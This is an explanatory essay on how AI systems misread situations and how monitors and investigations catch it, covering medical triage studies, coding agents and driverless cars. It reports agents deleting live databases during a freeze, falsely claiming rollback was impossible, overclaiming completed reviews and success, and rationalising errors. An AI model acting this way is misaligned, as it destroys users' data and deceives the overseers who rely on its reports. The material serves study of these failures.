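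ChatGPT Health under-triaged 52% of the emergencies, meaning it recommended less urgent care than the physicians had. Some of those patients had diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes. The tool also over-triaged 65% of the non-urgent cases, according to AAFP's *Artificial Intelligence Health Tools for the General Public Fall Short*. In borderline cases, its advice shifted, mostly towards less urgent care, when the message mentioned friends or family who played down the symptoms.

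OpenAI objected that people don't use ChatGPT Health this way. A spokesperson told Medical Economics that it is meant for conversations in which patients answer follow-up questions. The test's instructions forbade the chatbot to ask follow-up questions and required it to choose one of four letters, from A (stay at home) to D (go to the emergency department now).

Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, broke down the 52% figure. It represented 33 of 64 responses, all to versions of four cases, and 28 of the 33 concerned asthma. The team then gave the basic version of each of those four cases to six general models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, varying the wording of the case and the form of the answer.

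| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Emergencies under-triaged |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One of four letters | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | Free text | 50% |
| Rewritten as a patient might put it | One of four letters | 21% |

The under-triaged answers that make up the 50% were all scored C, for seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. The typical reply about ketoacidosis told the patient to check their glucose and ketones now, be seen that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't take them, but the LLM judges scored only the main recommendation. A physician who reviewed two of these replies considered both safe and doubted that the asthma cases required the emergency department.

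The 52% is therefore a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health fails in an emergency. But Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and their results don't show that it is safe. A reply such as "go to hospital if your ketones are high" helps only if the patient reads that far, has a ketone meter and follows the instruction. Bean and colleagues' participants often failed to act on correct information that was in the chat.

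### Whether newer models ask more

The usual reply to the Oxford-led study is that newer models ask for missing information. Axios' *40 million people turn to ChatGPT for health care* (2026) reports that GPT-5 models are more likely to ask follow-up questions. Using a keyword count, Fraile Navarro and colleagues found at least one direct question in 37% of the models' free-text answers, ranging from 17% for Claude Opus to 52% for Gemini 3 Flash.

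In July 2026, Hua, Ayubcha and colleagues examined which questions current models ask and when. They gave three models, one each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, four cases that open with a vague message and reveal the danger later. They ran each case once per model with no instructions, then with a short instruction to ask the most important questions before giving advice.

| First reply, out of 12 | No instruction | Told to ask first |
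|---|---|---|
| Asked three or more questions relevant to urgency | 8 | 12 |
| Gave home-care advice before any answer from the patient | 9 | 0 |

Without the instruction, the models usually gave advice before asking questions. In one case, the patient writes "throwing up feel sick maybe food poisoning" and later turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped insulin. Without the instruction, none of the three models asked about long-term illness or regular medicines in its first reply. With it, only one did, although all three asked at least three questions. The number of questions is therefore a weak measure of whether a model has identified what information is missing.

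*Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (2026) argues more broadly that training teaches a model to continue the text in front of it, but not to notice what is missing. The effect of a few lines of instruction suggests that part of the problem is habit, and is easier to fix than the paper implies. Habit does not explain the missing question about diabetes as easily, though four cases are too few to settle the cause.

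Larger tests also find that instructions help only up to a point. In *CARE-Bench*, Hua, Na and Ayubcha (2026) had eleven models advise patients who disclosed their symptoms over several messages, and scored the advice after each message as one of four actions. A short instruction improved ten of the eleven models. The best score was 50 without the instruction and 63 with it, on a 100-point scale that gives each action equal weight. Asking a question doesn't help if the model disregards the answer, and *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that models stuck to the patient's first complaint as more evidence came in. Repeating the Oxford-led study with a current model would be the most direct way to learn whether real patients now fare better.

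### How an agent forms a picture of its environment

A software agent works in a loop. The LLM receives the task, chooses an action such as running a command, and gets back the output. It then chooses the next action from the task and the record so far. *Safe Actions Alone Do Not Ensure Safe Agents* (2026) writes this as:

*a*ₜ₊₁ ~ π(· | *x*, *τ*ₜ)

Here *x* is the task, *τ*ₜ is the list of the first *t* actions with the output each returned, and π gives the probability of each possible next action. The environment affects the agent's choice only through the outputs in *τ*ₜ and whatever the user wrote in *x*.

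An agent that lists the tables in a database might get back "customers, orders, invoices". A company's live database and a practice copy would both return this list, so the agent can't tell from it which one it is using. If the agent assumes it is using the copy, it may be relying on the user's instructions or a name in a settings file, or it may have no evidence.

The agent may also have to guess what its own action did. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) distinguishes between an action, its effect and what the agent observes, because a reply can be inconclusive whether or not the change went through. If a payment request times out, an agent that assumes it failed and tries again may charge the customer twice.

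Even clear output may not affect what an agent does. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore* (2026), researchers planted task solutions where agents would come across them. In some attempts, an agent found the solution but carried on with its original plan instead of using it. To learn whether the agents had suspected a trap, the researchers had an LLM judge read their written reasoning. On one set of programming tasks, the agent never mentioned the solution in more than 96% of these attempts.

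### The deleted database at Replit

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, an online community for software entrepreneurs, was building an application with Replit's coding agent. He had ordered a code freeze, which meant the agent should change nothing. On the ninth day he discovered that it had deleted his live database.

Developers normally keep a live ("production") database separate from a "development" copy that they can safely break. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed that the agent "in development deleted data from the production database" (SFist, 2025). According to Fortune (2025), Replit then began separating the two databases automatically and added a mode in which the agent can plan but not change the code.

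The agent also told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the data with a rollback, which returns an application to an earlier saved state. He later posted that the rollback had worked, according to LatestLY. The Stack pointed out that Replit's documentation described the feature as covering database changes.

The public evidence consists mainly of Lemkin's posts and screenshots and Masad's statement, and it supports some conclusions better than others.

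| Point | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent was working in development and deleted production data | Masad's statement |
| The agent said a rollback was impossible, and it was wrong | Its message, and the successful rollback |
| The agent took the live database for something it could safely change | Fits the outcome, but no published record confirms it |
| The agent "panicked" | Only its own later account |

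The false statement about the rollback is the clearest misreading. A competent developer would have checked the documentation or tried the feature before telling a customer that the data was gone. It is less clear whether a misreading caused the deletion. The agent may have mistaken the live database for the copy, or it may have recognized the database as live and disregarded the freeze, which would be a wrong goal. The damage would be the same in either case, but the commands the agent ran just before the deletion, and their output, could help show which happened.

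### The agent's own explanation

Tom's Hardware quoted Lemkin as asking the agent, "So you deleted our entire database without permission during a code and action freeze?" The agent replied that it had panicked, and called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment". Many headlines repeated this as a confession.

An LLM produces such an explanation like any other reply, by continuing the text it has been given. Here that text included the earlier commands and outputs, which are real evidence, but also an accusation that stated what the agent had done and why it was wrong. Because LLMs are trained on human writing, "I panicked" is a likely continuation whatever led to the deletion. The agent had also just been wrong about the rollback, which is a simpler matter than its own reasons for acting.

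Experiments support this doubt. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* (2026) asked three models to explain another program's demonstrably wrong actions. The models gave a fluent justification in 16, 16 and 19 of 20 cases, for example by presenting the wrong action as caution about costs. The sample is small and at least two of the models are old, but the result shows how easily a model can give a plausible reason for an action that had none.

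Agents are also unreliable when reporting plain facts in their own records. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents left at least one required file completely unread in 67.9% of runs. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of the reports on those runs were misleading because they claimed a full review or didn't mention the unread files. *Failure-Transparent Agents* (2026) found that agents sometimes claimed success after a tool had visibly failed, and did so much less often when they had to report their evidence in a set structure.

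An agent's explanation of its mistake can still suggest what to look for. In April 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 4.6 in the coding tool Cursor deleted the live data of PocketOS, a startup, while working in "staging", an area for trying out changes. According to Tom's Hardware, the agent later wrote that it had "guessed" the deletion would affect only staging and hadn't verified this. Its message began by repeating a rule in its instructions against guessing, so the word "guessed" may have come from that rule. But its claim that it didn't verify can be checked. If the log contains no command that inspected the storage volume before the deletion, that claim is true.

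The log would also provide evidence about the systems around the agent, which its apology could not. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database* reports that the hosting company's software let a single request erase the volume and its backups without confirmation, and that the agent had an access key with broad permissions. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, emphasized these weaknesses more than the model's decision. They explain why the mistake did so much damage, but misreading the volume would be a comprehension failure even if a confirmation step had prevented the deletion.

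### How often agents act without checking

Single incidents can't show how common such errors are. Lin, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *From Evidence to Action*, built 656 test cases in areas such as customer service, healthcare and software operations. In one, a customer wants a refund for a duplicate charge. Before issuing it, the agent has to confirm that this particular charge is a duplicate and qualifies for a refund, and establish the amount. It can't rely on the record of a different charge for the same amount.

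For each run, a program recorded which facts the agent had established before it acted, and from which source. It ignored the agent's explanations. The team tested five models, each with two sets of surrounding software. The table shows each model with the software associated with its own family.

| Model | Right verdict on a proposed action | Single-action task fully correct | Acted before establishing the required evidence |
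|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 60% | 39% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 53% | 46% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97% | 61% | 39% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash | 92% | 59% | 37% |
| GLM-5.2 | 98% | 32% | 67% |

In the first column, the model only had to say whether a proposed action should go ahead, be blocked or wait. In the other two, it had to find the evidence and act, and the last column covers only runs in which it attempted an action. Across all ten set-ups, agents acted too early in 37% to 67% of those runs. When they acted after establishing all the necessary facts, they acted correctly at least 93% of the time in nine of the ten set-ups. Their main weakness was finding the facts, and a test that gave them a complete written description would not reveal that weakness.

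Acting early is not always harmful. The refund may be justified even if the agent never checked, and the researchers decided which facts it had to check. A second experiment gives stronger evidence. The researchers made one decisive record unavailable in 43 of the single-action cases, so no amount of checking could justify the action. Three agents acted less often than before, but still acted in 47% to 53% of the runs. An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't mean an action is safe had no clear effect.

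Oddly, the agents acted less often when the requester said that someone had already checked the missing record and found it satisfactory. The number of runs with an action fell from 23 to 6, from 20 to 10 and from 23 to 6. Perhaps the claim drew attention to the missing record because it conflicted with what the tools returned. Lin and colleagues note that their records of the runs show what evidence an agent had, but not what it relied on.

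An agent that starts from a wrong value rarely flags it later. *AgentPerturb* (2026) altered the information given to agents and examined 30 runs in which DeepSeek-V4-Flash failed a task it had completed with the original information. In 27 of them, the model never mentioned that a value or conclusion might be wrong. The most common response, in 13 runs, was to accept a corrupted value and carry it through to the final output.

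Programming agents do something similar with their own mistakes. In *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, Cuadron and Gupta (2026) gave ten agents chains of 20 requests, with each request building on the code left by the one before. The agents completed 95% of requests taken singly but only 51% of chains. A large drop is expected because small risks add up over 20 requests. If each request had an independent 95% chance of success, about 36% of chains would run without a single failure, and 39% actually did.

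Comparing how agents handle the same request on different starting code gives better evidence that unnoticed mistakes matter. Agents did nearly as well on their own code as on human developers' code, provided that hidden tests had confirmed their code was correct. When they had failed an earlier request without noticing, they failed the next one 9 to 19 percentage points more often than on the human developers' code. They had declared the earlier work finished because it passed tests they had written themselves. When Cuadron and Gupta asked models to judge whether a finished piece of code was correct, the models were right 53% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

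## Catching misreadings while the system is running

Cuadron and Gupta could tell that their agents' code was wrong because they had hidden tests. Once a system is in use, no one has the correct answers in advance. For example, no one has labelled the street ahead of a driverless car or settled what a student's latest explanation means. A monitor therefore has to estimate from other evidence whether the system's reading is wrong.

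Developers mostly use three signals: how confident the system is, how much the input differs from its training data, and whether the system gives the same answer when asked again. All three come from the system itself, and a mistake it makes every time can leave them all looking normal.

### Confidence and calibration

A network that labels objects gives each possible label a score, and the software converts the scores into probabilities that add up to 1:

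*p*ᵢ = exp(*z*ᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ⱼ)

Here *z*ᵢ is the score for label *i*. The highest probability serves as the network's confidence. An LLM also computes a probability for each fragment of text, but that probability depends partly on wording, and a tutor can word the same diagnosis in many ways. Developers can instead ask the model how sure it is. For example, the testing firm Artificial Analysis runs a set of 1,000 hard exam questions whose standard prompt requests a confidence score with every answer.

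A system is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that it gets 80% of the cases right in which its confidence is 80%. To check this, engineers sort cases with known answers into groups of similar confidence and compare each group's average confidence with its accuracy. The expected calibration error averages the gaps, weighted by the size of each group:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵍ / *N*) × |accuracyᵍ − confidenceᵍ|

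Suppose a network labels 600 objects with 95% confidence and gets 90% of them right, and labels another 400 with 70% confidence and gets 70% right. The average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is 0.6 × 0.05 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.03. If a network is overconfident throughout, engineers can divide all its scores by a constant larger than 1 before converting them to probabilities. This lowers its confidence without changing which label ranks first.

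A calibrated system may still be unable to tell its good readings from its bad ones. Suppose 95% of stationary cars near the kerb are parked, and a network labels all of them as parked with 95% confidence. The network is perfectly calibrated on these cars, but it is just as confident when it mistakes queuing cars for parked ones. Engineers could find the problem by checking calibration separately for cars with lit brake lights, but they would first have to suspect that brake lights matter. A calibration check also applies only to conditions like those in its test cases, so a network calibrated on dry streets may be badly overconfident in snow.

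The network's internal activity may be a better guide than its output to whether an answer is correct. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, cites evidence that this activity can indicate correctness even when the output is overconfident. To use it, developers usually train a small classifier on questions with known answers, but the classifier may fail on questions that differ from those.

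### Inputs unlike the training data

A driving network that was never trained on horse-drawn carts will still give one a label, because its probabilities have to add up to 1 across the labels it has. Novelty detection, known in research papers as "out-of-distribution detection", aims to flag such inputs before the car acts on the label.

The detector usually works on features, the numbers with which the network represents a scene internally. Engineers record the features of the training images and compute their average, *μ*, and a matrix, *C*, that captures how they vary together. For a new scene with features *x*, a common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

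*d* = √[(*x* − *μ*)ᵀ *C*⁻¹ (*x* − *μ*)]

The detector flags the scene if *d* is above a threshold. Because *d* depends on *C*, the detector can catch an unusual combination of ordinary values. Suppose there are only two features, a car's distance from the kerb and the brightness of its rear lights, each measured in standard deviations from its average. Cars far from the kerb are usually in traffic and often braking, so let the correlation between the two features be 0.9. A car 1.5 standard deviations further from the kerb than average, with lights 1.5 standard deviations brighter, has a *d* of about 1.5. A car 1.5 standard deviations closer to the kerb than average, with equally bright lights, could well be standing in a queue, and its *d* is about 6.7.

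This works only if the network's features include the brake lights. A network that has learned to ignore them will represent a queue at the kerb almost exactly as it represents parked cars, so the distance will be small and the detector will miss the misreading for the same reason the network made it.

Novelty detection would also miss the tutor's mistake, because applying the whole-number rule to decimals is too common an error to register as novel. Many novel inputs are harmless, such as a bus with an unfamiliar advertisement on its side. If engineers set the threshold so that the detector flags 1% of familiar scenes, a car that assesses 2,000 scenes a day will raise about 20 false alarms. Novelty detection is better suited to recognizing that a car has left its operating limits, for example when fog makes every camera image unlike the clear-weather images in its training data.

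### Semantic entropy

An LLM chooses each fragment of its reply partly at random, so the same question can produce different answers. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) used this variation as a warning sign. For example, a model asked for the target of the drug sotorasib sometimes correctly answers KRAS G12C and sometimes answers KRAS G12D. The paper calls such errors confabulations, meaning answers that are both wrong and arbitrary.

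The method takes a question and samples several answers from the model, ten in the main experiments. A language model then compares the answers and puts two of them in the same group if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one answer. If *p*ᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*, the semantic entropy is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose a developer has the tutor diagnose the decimal mistake ten times. Six replies identify the whole-number rule, three call the mistake a slip, and one suggests that the student misread the question:

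*H* = −(0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.31 + 0.36 + 0.23 = 0.90

Ten different diagnoses would give a score of ln 10, or about 2.30. Ten that agree give −1 × ln 1, which is 0. The score is 0 whether all ten replies correctly identify the whole-number rule or all ten wrongly call the mistake a slip, so it cannot distinguish a consistent misreading from a consistent correct reading.

Farquhar and colleagues wrote that semantic entropy does not help when a model is systematically wrong. They tested it on 30 combinations of models and question sets, using models that are now old. They measured AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer gets a higher entropy than a randomly chosen right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. Semantic entropy averaged 0.790, compared with 0.691 for the same calculation without grouping by meaning and 0.687 for a classifier trained on the models'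 internal activity. The classifier did worse on unfamiliar kinds of question.

Later results are lower, partly because researchers have applied the method to errors it was not designed for. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) used TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, which models tend to pick up from human writing. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was 0.58. Classifiers trained on internal activity reached 0.77 to 0.92 on the same set. The experiment sampled only five answers per question, which weakens the method. If a model gives a second answer 10% of the time, five samples will miss it 59% of the time and ten will miss it 35%.

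*BEACON* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone and 0.825 for the best run of a detector that combines it with 30 other measurements, including whether the answer stays the same when the question is reworded. The best run overstates the detector's typical performance, but not by enough to explain the whole gap. Semantic entropy seems most useful as one signal among several.

Rewording a question can expose some errors that a model repeats whenever it is asked in the same words. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) distinguishes errors that persist however the developer changes the prompt from errors that a model makes on one wording but not on another with the same meaning. Sampling ten answers to a single wording can miss the second kind entirely. Asking for the diagnosis in five different ways, with two samples each, also takes ten answers and can reveal these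 errors as disagreement between answers.

The grouping step can also go wrong. Farquhar and colleagues describe a question about when a television service launched. Some answers gave the full date and others only the year, so the program put them in separate groups and wrongly flagged a correct answer. The problem is likely to be worse with diagnoses of students, since two descriptions of the same misconception can look quite different. *Self-Attention as Transport* (2026) points out another limit, which is that high entropy doesn't show what caused it. A tutor's ten diagnoses may disagree because the model is unreliable or because the student wrote too little for anyone to diagnose, and the tutor should ask the student for more only in the second case.

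The method needs computation and time, which limits where developers can use it. Generating ten answers takes roughly ten times the computation of generating one, and comparing them takes more, although *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) describes a way to estimate the entropy with fewer samples. A delay of a few seconds is acceptable for a tutor but usually not for a car approaching a queue, so engineers working on cars instead compare the outputs of several networks that run side by side. Networks trained on the same images may make the same mistakes as each other, much as LLM judges do.

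*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* proposes semantic entropy as a safety gate for medical advice, on the grounds that answers that agree are more trustworthy. This is true on average, but the gate can miss an error that all the answers share. If a patient types "throwing up" without mentioning diabetes or a skipped insulin injection, ten samples may all suggest food poisoning. The entropy would then be zero, and the gate would let the advice through.

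### When to abstain

A monitor's signal is useful only if it leads to a response. The simplest response is to abstain, which means giving no answer and passing the case to a person or asking for more information. Coverage is the share of cases that the system still handles. Lowering coverage should lower the error rate on those cases, and Farquhar and colleagues found that refusing the questions with the highest entropy raised accuracy on the rest.

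Consistent misreadings limit how many errors this method can catch. In an invented example, an AI tutor diagnoses 1,000 pieces of student work and misreads 100 of them, including 30 that it misreads the same way every time. The developer ranks all the work by semantic entropy and gives the most uncertain cases to a teacher.

| Given to the teacher | Handled by the tutor | Misread by the tutor | Error rate |
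|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 100 | 10% |
| 200 | 800 | 50 | 6.3% |
| 400 | 600 | 33 | 5.5% |
| 700 | 300 | 30 | 10% |

The first 200 cases handed to the teacher contain half the misreadings, so reviewing them is a good use of the teacher's time. After 400, almost all the remaining misreadings are the consistent ones. Handing over another 300 cases removes only three misreadings, and the error rate among the cases the tutor keeps rises back to 10%. A developer who measured the error rate only at high coverage would not anticipate this rise.

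Where to set the threshold depends on what each outcome costs. If *p* is the chance that the reading is right, handing over makes sense when:

(1 − *p*) × cost of a misreading > cost of asking a person

If a misdiagnosis wastes 20 minutes of a student's time and a question to the teacher takes 2 minutes, the tutor should ask whenever *p*, the probability that its diagnosis is right, is below 90%. The rule needs a calibrated *p*, and it values a student's time and a teacher's time equally, which a school might not accept.

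Abstaining also has risks for a car. The car can slow down, stop, or request remote assistance, but if it stops in a junction to wait for advice, it may block an ambulance. A tutor can give the student another question that would distinguish between the possible diagnoses, which is easier than answering or calling the teacher.

### What the person inherits

Suppose the driverless car behind the six waiting cars can't determine whether it can pass them. It sends a remote adviser a short video and the question "Is it clear to pass these parked cars?" The adviser checks the oncoming lane, finds it empty, and answers yes. The adviser is right that the lane is clear, but the question wrongly assumed that the cars were parked, and the adviser wasn't asked to check that.

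People can overrule a system's framing, and an attentive adviser might notice the brake lights. But the adviser has a few seconds, sees only the views the car transmits, and has probably answered many similar questions in which the cars really were parked. Thomas and colleagues' warning about labelling from a model's suggestion applies more strongly here because the adviser is in a hurry. Advisers also make their own mistakes, as a remote assistant did in Austin, Texas, when asked about a stopped school bus.

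A better handover would show the adviser the scene and ask an open question, such as "What are these cars waiting for, if anything?", before revealing the car's label. This takes longer, so engineers may want to reserve it for manoeuvres that are dangerous if the label is wrong, such as crossing the centre line. They can test advisers by mixing in recorded scenes with false labels and counting how often the advisers correct them. The same test works for teachers who review a tutor's diagnoses.

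None of this helps if the car never asks. With a confidence of 95% in "parked", it simply pulls out.

### How often models guess

A handover requires the system to hold back when it should, and little has encouraged LLMs to learn this. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) attributes this to the tests that developers use to compare models, most of which reward guessing over admitting ignorance. It introduced a test that penalizes wrong answers and neither rewards nor penalizes abstentions.

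The current version has 3,000 factual questions on 42 topics, including law, health and software, which models answer without search or other tools. Another LLM, GPT-5.6 Luna, grades each response as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. What Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* calls the "hallucination rate" is:

incorrect ÷ (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This rate is how often a model guesses wrongly when it fails to give the correct answer. In late 2026, it ranged from 4% to 59% for leading models. In October, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon, and 50% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. In November, *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (Artificial Analysis, 2026) reported 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol.

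The 59% rate leaves out every question GPT-6.2 Astra got right, so it is not the share of all questions the model got wrong. That share, and the error rate among the questions a model fully answered, can be calculated from two other figures Artificial Analysis publishes: accuracy and a net score (the percentage correct minus the percentage incorrect). The table gives both rates for four models. Most of its figures are approximate because the published ones are rounded.

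| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Partial or no answer | Guessing rate | Errors among full answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 2% | 50% | 4% | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 65% | 17% | 17% | 50% | 21% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% | 57% | 13% |

These results show the same trade-off between coverage and error. Gemini 4 Argon fully answers only half the questions but is rarely wrong when it does. Claude Fable 5.2 answers about nine in ten and is wrong on one in eight of those. Fable has a slightly higher guessing rate than Opus 5.5, but it gives fewer wrong answers because it knows more. GPT-6.2 Astra ranks just below Fable in accuracy, so it must have failed to answer at least 21% of the questions correctly. Since its guessing rate is 59%, at least 12% of all its answers were wrong.

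A low rate doesn't mean a model is capable, either. A model that declined every question would score 0%, and the third-lowest rate on the firm's list, 8%, belongs to LFM3-1.7B, a very small model. The rate also varies with settings. Gemini 4 Carbon's is 4% at medium effort and 11% at high effort. And each model's rate covers a different set of questions, the ones it couldn't answer. The questions that the strongest models can't answer may be those with the most plausible wrong answers.

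The measure shows that developers can make a model guess less often without teaching it much more. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported in September that GPT-6 Astra's rate on the earlier version of the test was 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, with only a modest gain in accuracy. The rise to 59% in GPT-6.2 Astra suggests that the improvement is easy to lose. Buyers should also check what a "hallucination rate" counts. OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra first gave a rate of 4.2%, which the company later changed, according to Fortune (2026).

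The test is only indirect evidence about comprehension failures. Its questions concern missing knowledge, and a model that declines to name an obscure court case may still be sure that a student's misconception is a careless mistake. To guess less often about students, the tutor would have to recognize when a student's words can be read in more than one way. Developers could measure whether it does by adapting the test to recorded student work, including examples where teachers agree that nobody could diagnose the error.

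### Why outsiders often see it first

In October 2025 the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) opened an investigation of Waymo, Alphabet's driverless-taxi company. The investigation followed a video from Atlanta of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus that had its lights flashing and stop arm out, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Schools supplied much of the later evidence. Those in Austin recorded 19 violations and those in Atlanta reported six, according to St-Pierre's *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (2026).

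Waymo may have found some of these cases itself, but a car's own monitors would probably miss them. *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (Coglianese, 2026) reports that the fault could make a car pass a school bus after first slowing or stopping for it. A monitor that looks for collisions or hard braking would find neither, and one that checks whether the car responded to the bus would find that it did. If the software had determined that it was safe to continue, the log would show a normal drive.

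Unlike the system's own signals, outsiders bring separate evidence and judge it by a different standard. A camera on the school bus records the stop arm and the passing car regardless of how the car's software interpreted them. A police officer knows what the traffic law requires at that spot. A passenger can see that the drivers of the "parked" cars are sitting at the wheel. A teacher may see a student using the whole-number rule on a paper test a week after the AI tutor recorded the exercise as complete.

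Outside reports are also a way to check the monitor. Suppose that in one month a company's monitor flags 40 cases of cars overtaking queues at traffic lights, roadside cameras catch 30, and 10 cases appear on both lists. The monitor found 10 of the 30 cases on film, so its detection rate is about 33%. If the two sources work independently, the total number of cases is roughly:

(40 × 30) ÷ 10 = 120

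The company knows of 60 separate cases, so about 60 more have probably gone undetected. Ecologists use the same calculation to estimate animal populations from two rounds of trapping. The true total is higher than 120 if the most blatant cases are more likely to appear on both lists, which seems plausible.

### Organising field reports

A report from outside is only useful if someone can match it with what the system recorded. For a self-driving car, the reporter needs an easy way to give the time, the place and the vehicle's number, along with any photo or video. For an AI tutor, a button that attaches the transcript provides most of the information needed. The form should have reporters describe what happened before they say what went wrong, because a passer-by who writes "the car didn't see the bus" is guessing at a cause, and that guess can bias whoever reads the report.

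The company then has to save the logs for the surrounding minutes before the system overwrites them. An engineer compares the report with the log and records what the system took the situation to be and whether any monitor flagged a problem. The most valuable cases are those in which every signal looked normal, because they reveal misreadings that the monitors can't detect. Engineers can then search the whole fleet's logs for similar scenes. After a report of a car passing a queue, for example, they can look for every case in which a car overtook stationary cars with lit brake lights, including cases that no one reported.

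It helps to sort the reports by situation instead of by harm. A car that passes a stopped school bus when no child is crossing may have made the same mistake as a car that injures a child. Reports of the harmless cases will usually arrive first and in larger numbers.

The number of reports is a poor estimate of how often failures occur. Austin's 19 violations and Atlanta's six don't show that the cars behaved worse in Austin, since the totals also depend on how many stopped buses the cars met and how closely each school district watched. People also report things that annoy them, such as a car that waits too long, and some reports will be wrong. To find unreported failures, the company can have people review a random sample of trips or lessons that nobody complained about.

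AI tutors need checking during use more than driving systems do, because a student who still has a misconception has no reason to complain about a lesson that ended with praise. A school could give a few students a short paper exercise each week on topics the tutor has marked as finished, and send the developer any misconceptions the exercise reveals, along with the lesson transcripts.

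## Investigating an incident to find the step that went wrong

A report from a passer-by or a school usually shows what a system did, but not why. If a driverless car pulls out past a queue at a red light, its cameras may have missed the brake lights, or its software may have mistaken the waiting cars for parked ones. The software may also have recognised the queue and passed it anyway, or a remote adviser may have told the car to go. Each cause needs a different fix, so an investigator has to find the step that went wrong.

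### Five questions and the records that answer them

The investigator can ask five questions, roughly in the order the car processes information. The right-hand column shows what the records might contain for the invented car that misread the queue, supposing it had also asked an adviser whether it could pass.

| Question | Record that answers it | The misread queue |
|---|---|---|
| Did the sensors pick it up? | Raw camera, radar and lidar data, and the fault log | Clear images of six cars with lit brake lights |
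| Did the software identify it? | The list of objects, with every label and the time it changed | Six parked cars |
| Did it forecast what would happen next? | The paths it predicted for other road users | All six cars stay where they are |
| Did it choose the right response? | Its planned paths, and its commands to the brakes and steering | Cross the centre line and pass |
| Did a human adviser make a mistake? | The question, the images the adviser received, and the reply | "Is it clear to pass these parked cars?" "Yes" |

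The first three questions roughly follow Endsley's levels. The car first went wrong at the second question, and everything after that followed from the wrong label.

To see that the label was wrong, the investigator needs evidence that doesn't depend on the car's interpretation, such as the raw images or footage from a roadside camera. The clocks used for these records also have to agree. If they differ by half a second, a car that identified a pedestrian late can look like one that identified her in time but braked late.

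NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), a letter to Waymo about school buses, shows how a regulator obtains these records. For incidents without a crash, NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before the possible violation to at least 30 seconds after. Waymo also had to show, synchronized with the video, the car's planned paths, the paths it predicted for others, and everyone's speed. The company had to provide video of any remote assistance, identify the software version, and say whether the car was within its operating limits. It also had to explain each decision briefly and add further views of the car's perception or planning if the video didn't make the reason clear.

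A software maker's explanation of what went wrong is better evidence than an LLM's account of its own mistake, because the maker's engineers can look up the values the software computed. But the maker has a stake in the investigation's findings, so the investigator still has to check the explanation against the records.

The first wrong step isn't always the one that mattered most. To test how much a step mattered, engineers can replay the recorded sensor data, correct that step's output, and let the rest of the software run. If the car still pulls out after they change "parked" to "queue", the label alone didn't cause the manoeuvre. This is a perturbation test on a real event. If the car's software produces no separate labels, the engineers have to alter the scene instead.

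The same order works for an AI tutor. The investigator first checks whether the model's input included the student's explanation, then reads the tutor's diagnosis, if it wrote one, then its reply, and finally any changes a human reviewer made.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car run by the ride-hailing company Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with an operator in the driver's seat who was supposed to take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates crashes, obtained data from the car's logs and a playback of what its sensors had recorded. The driving system had reported no sensor or system failures on the trip, according to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*.

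Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the impact, when the car was about 110 metres away. The NTSB's final report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), lists how the software classified her after that.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
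| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's way |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | Along the car's own lane |

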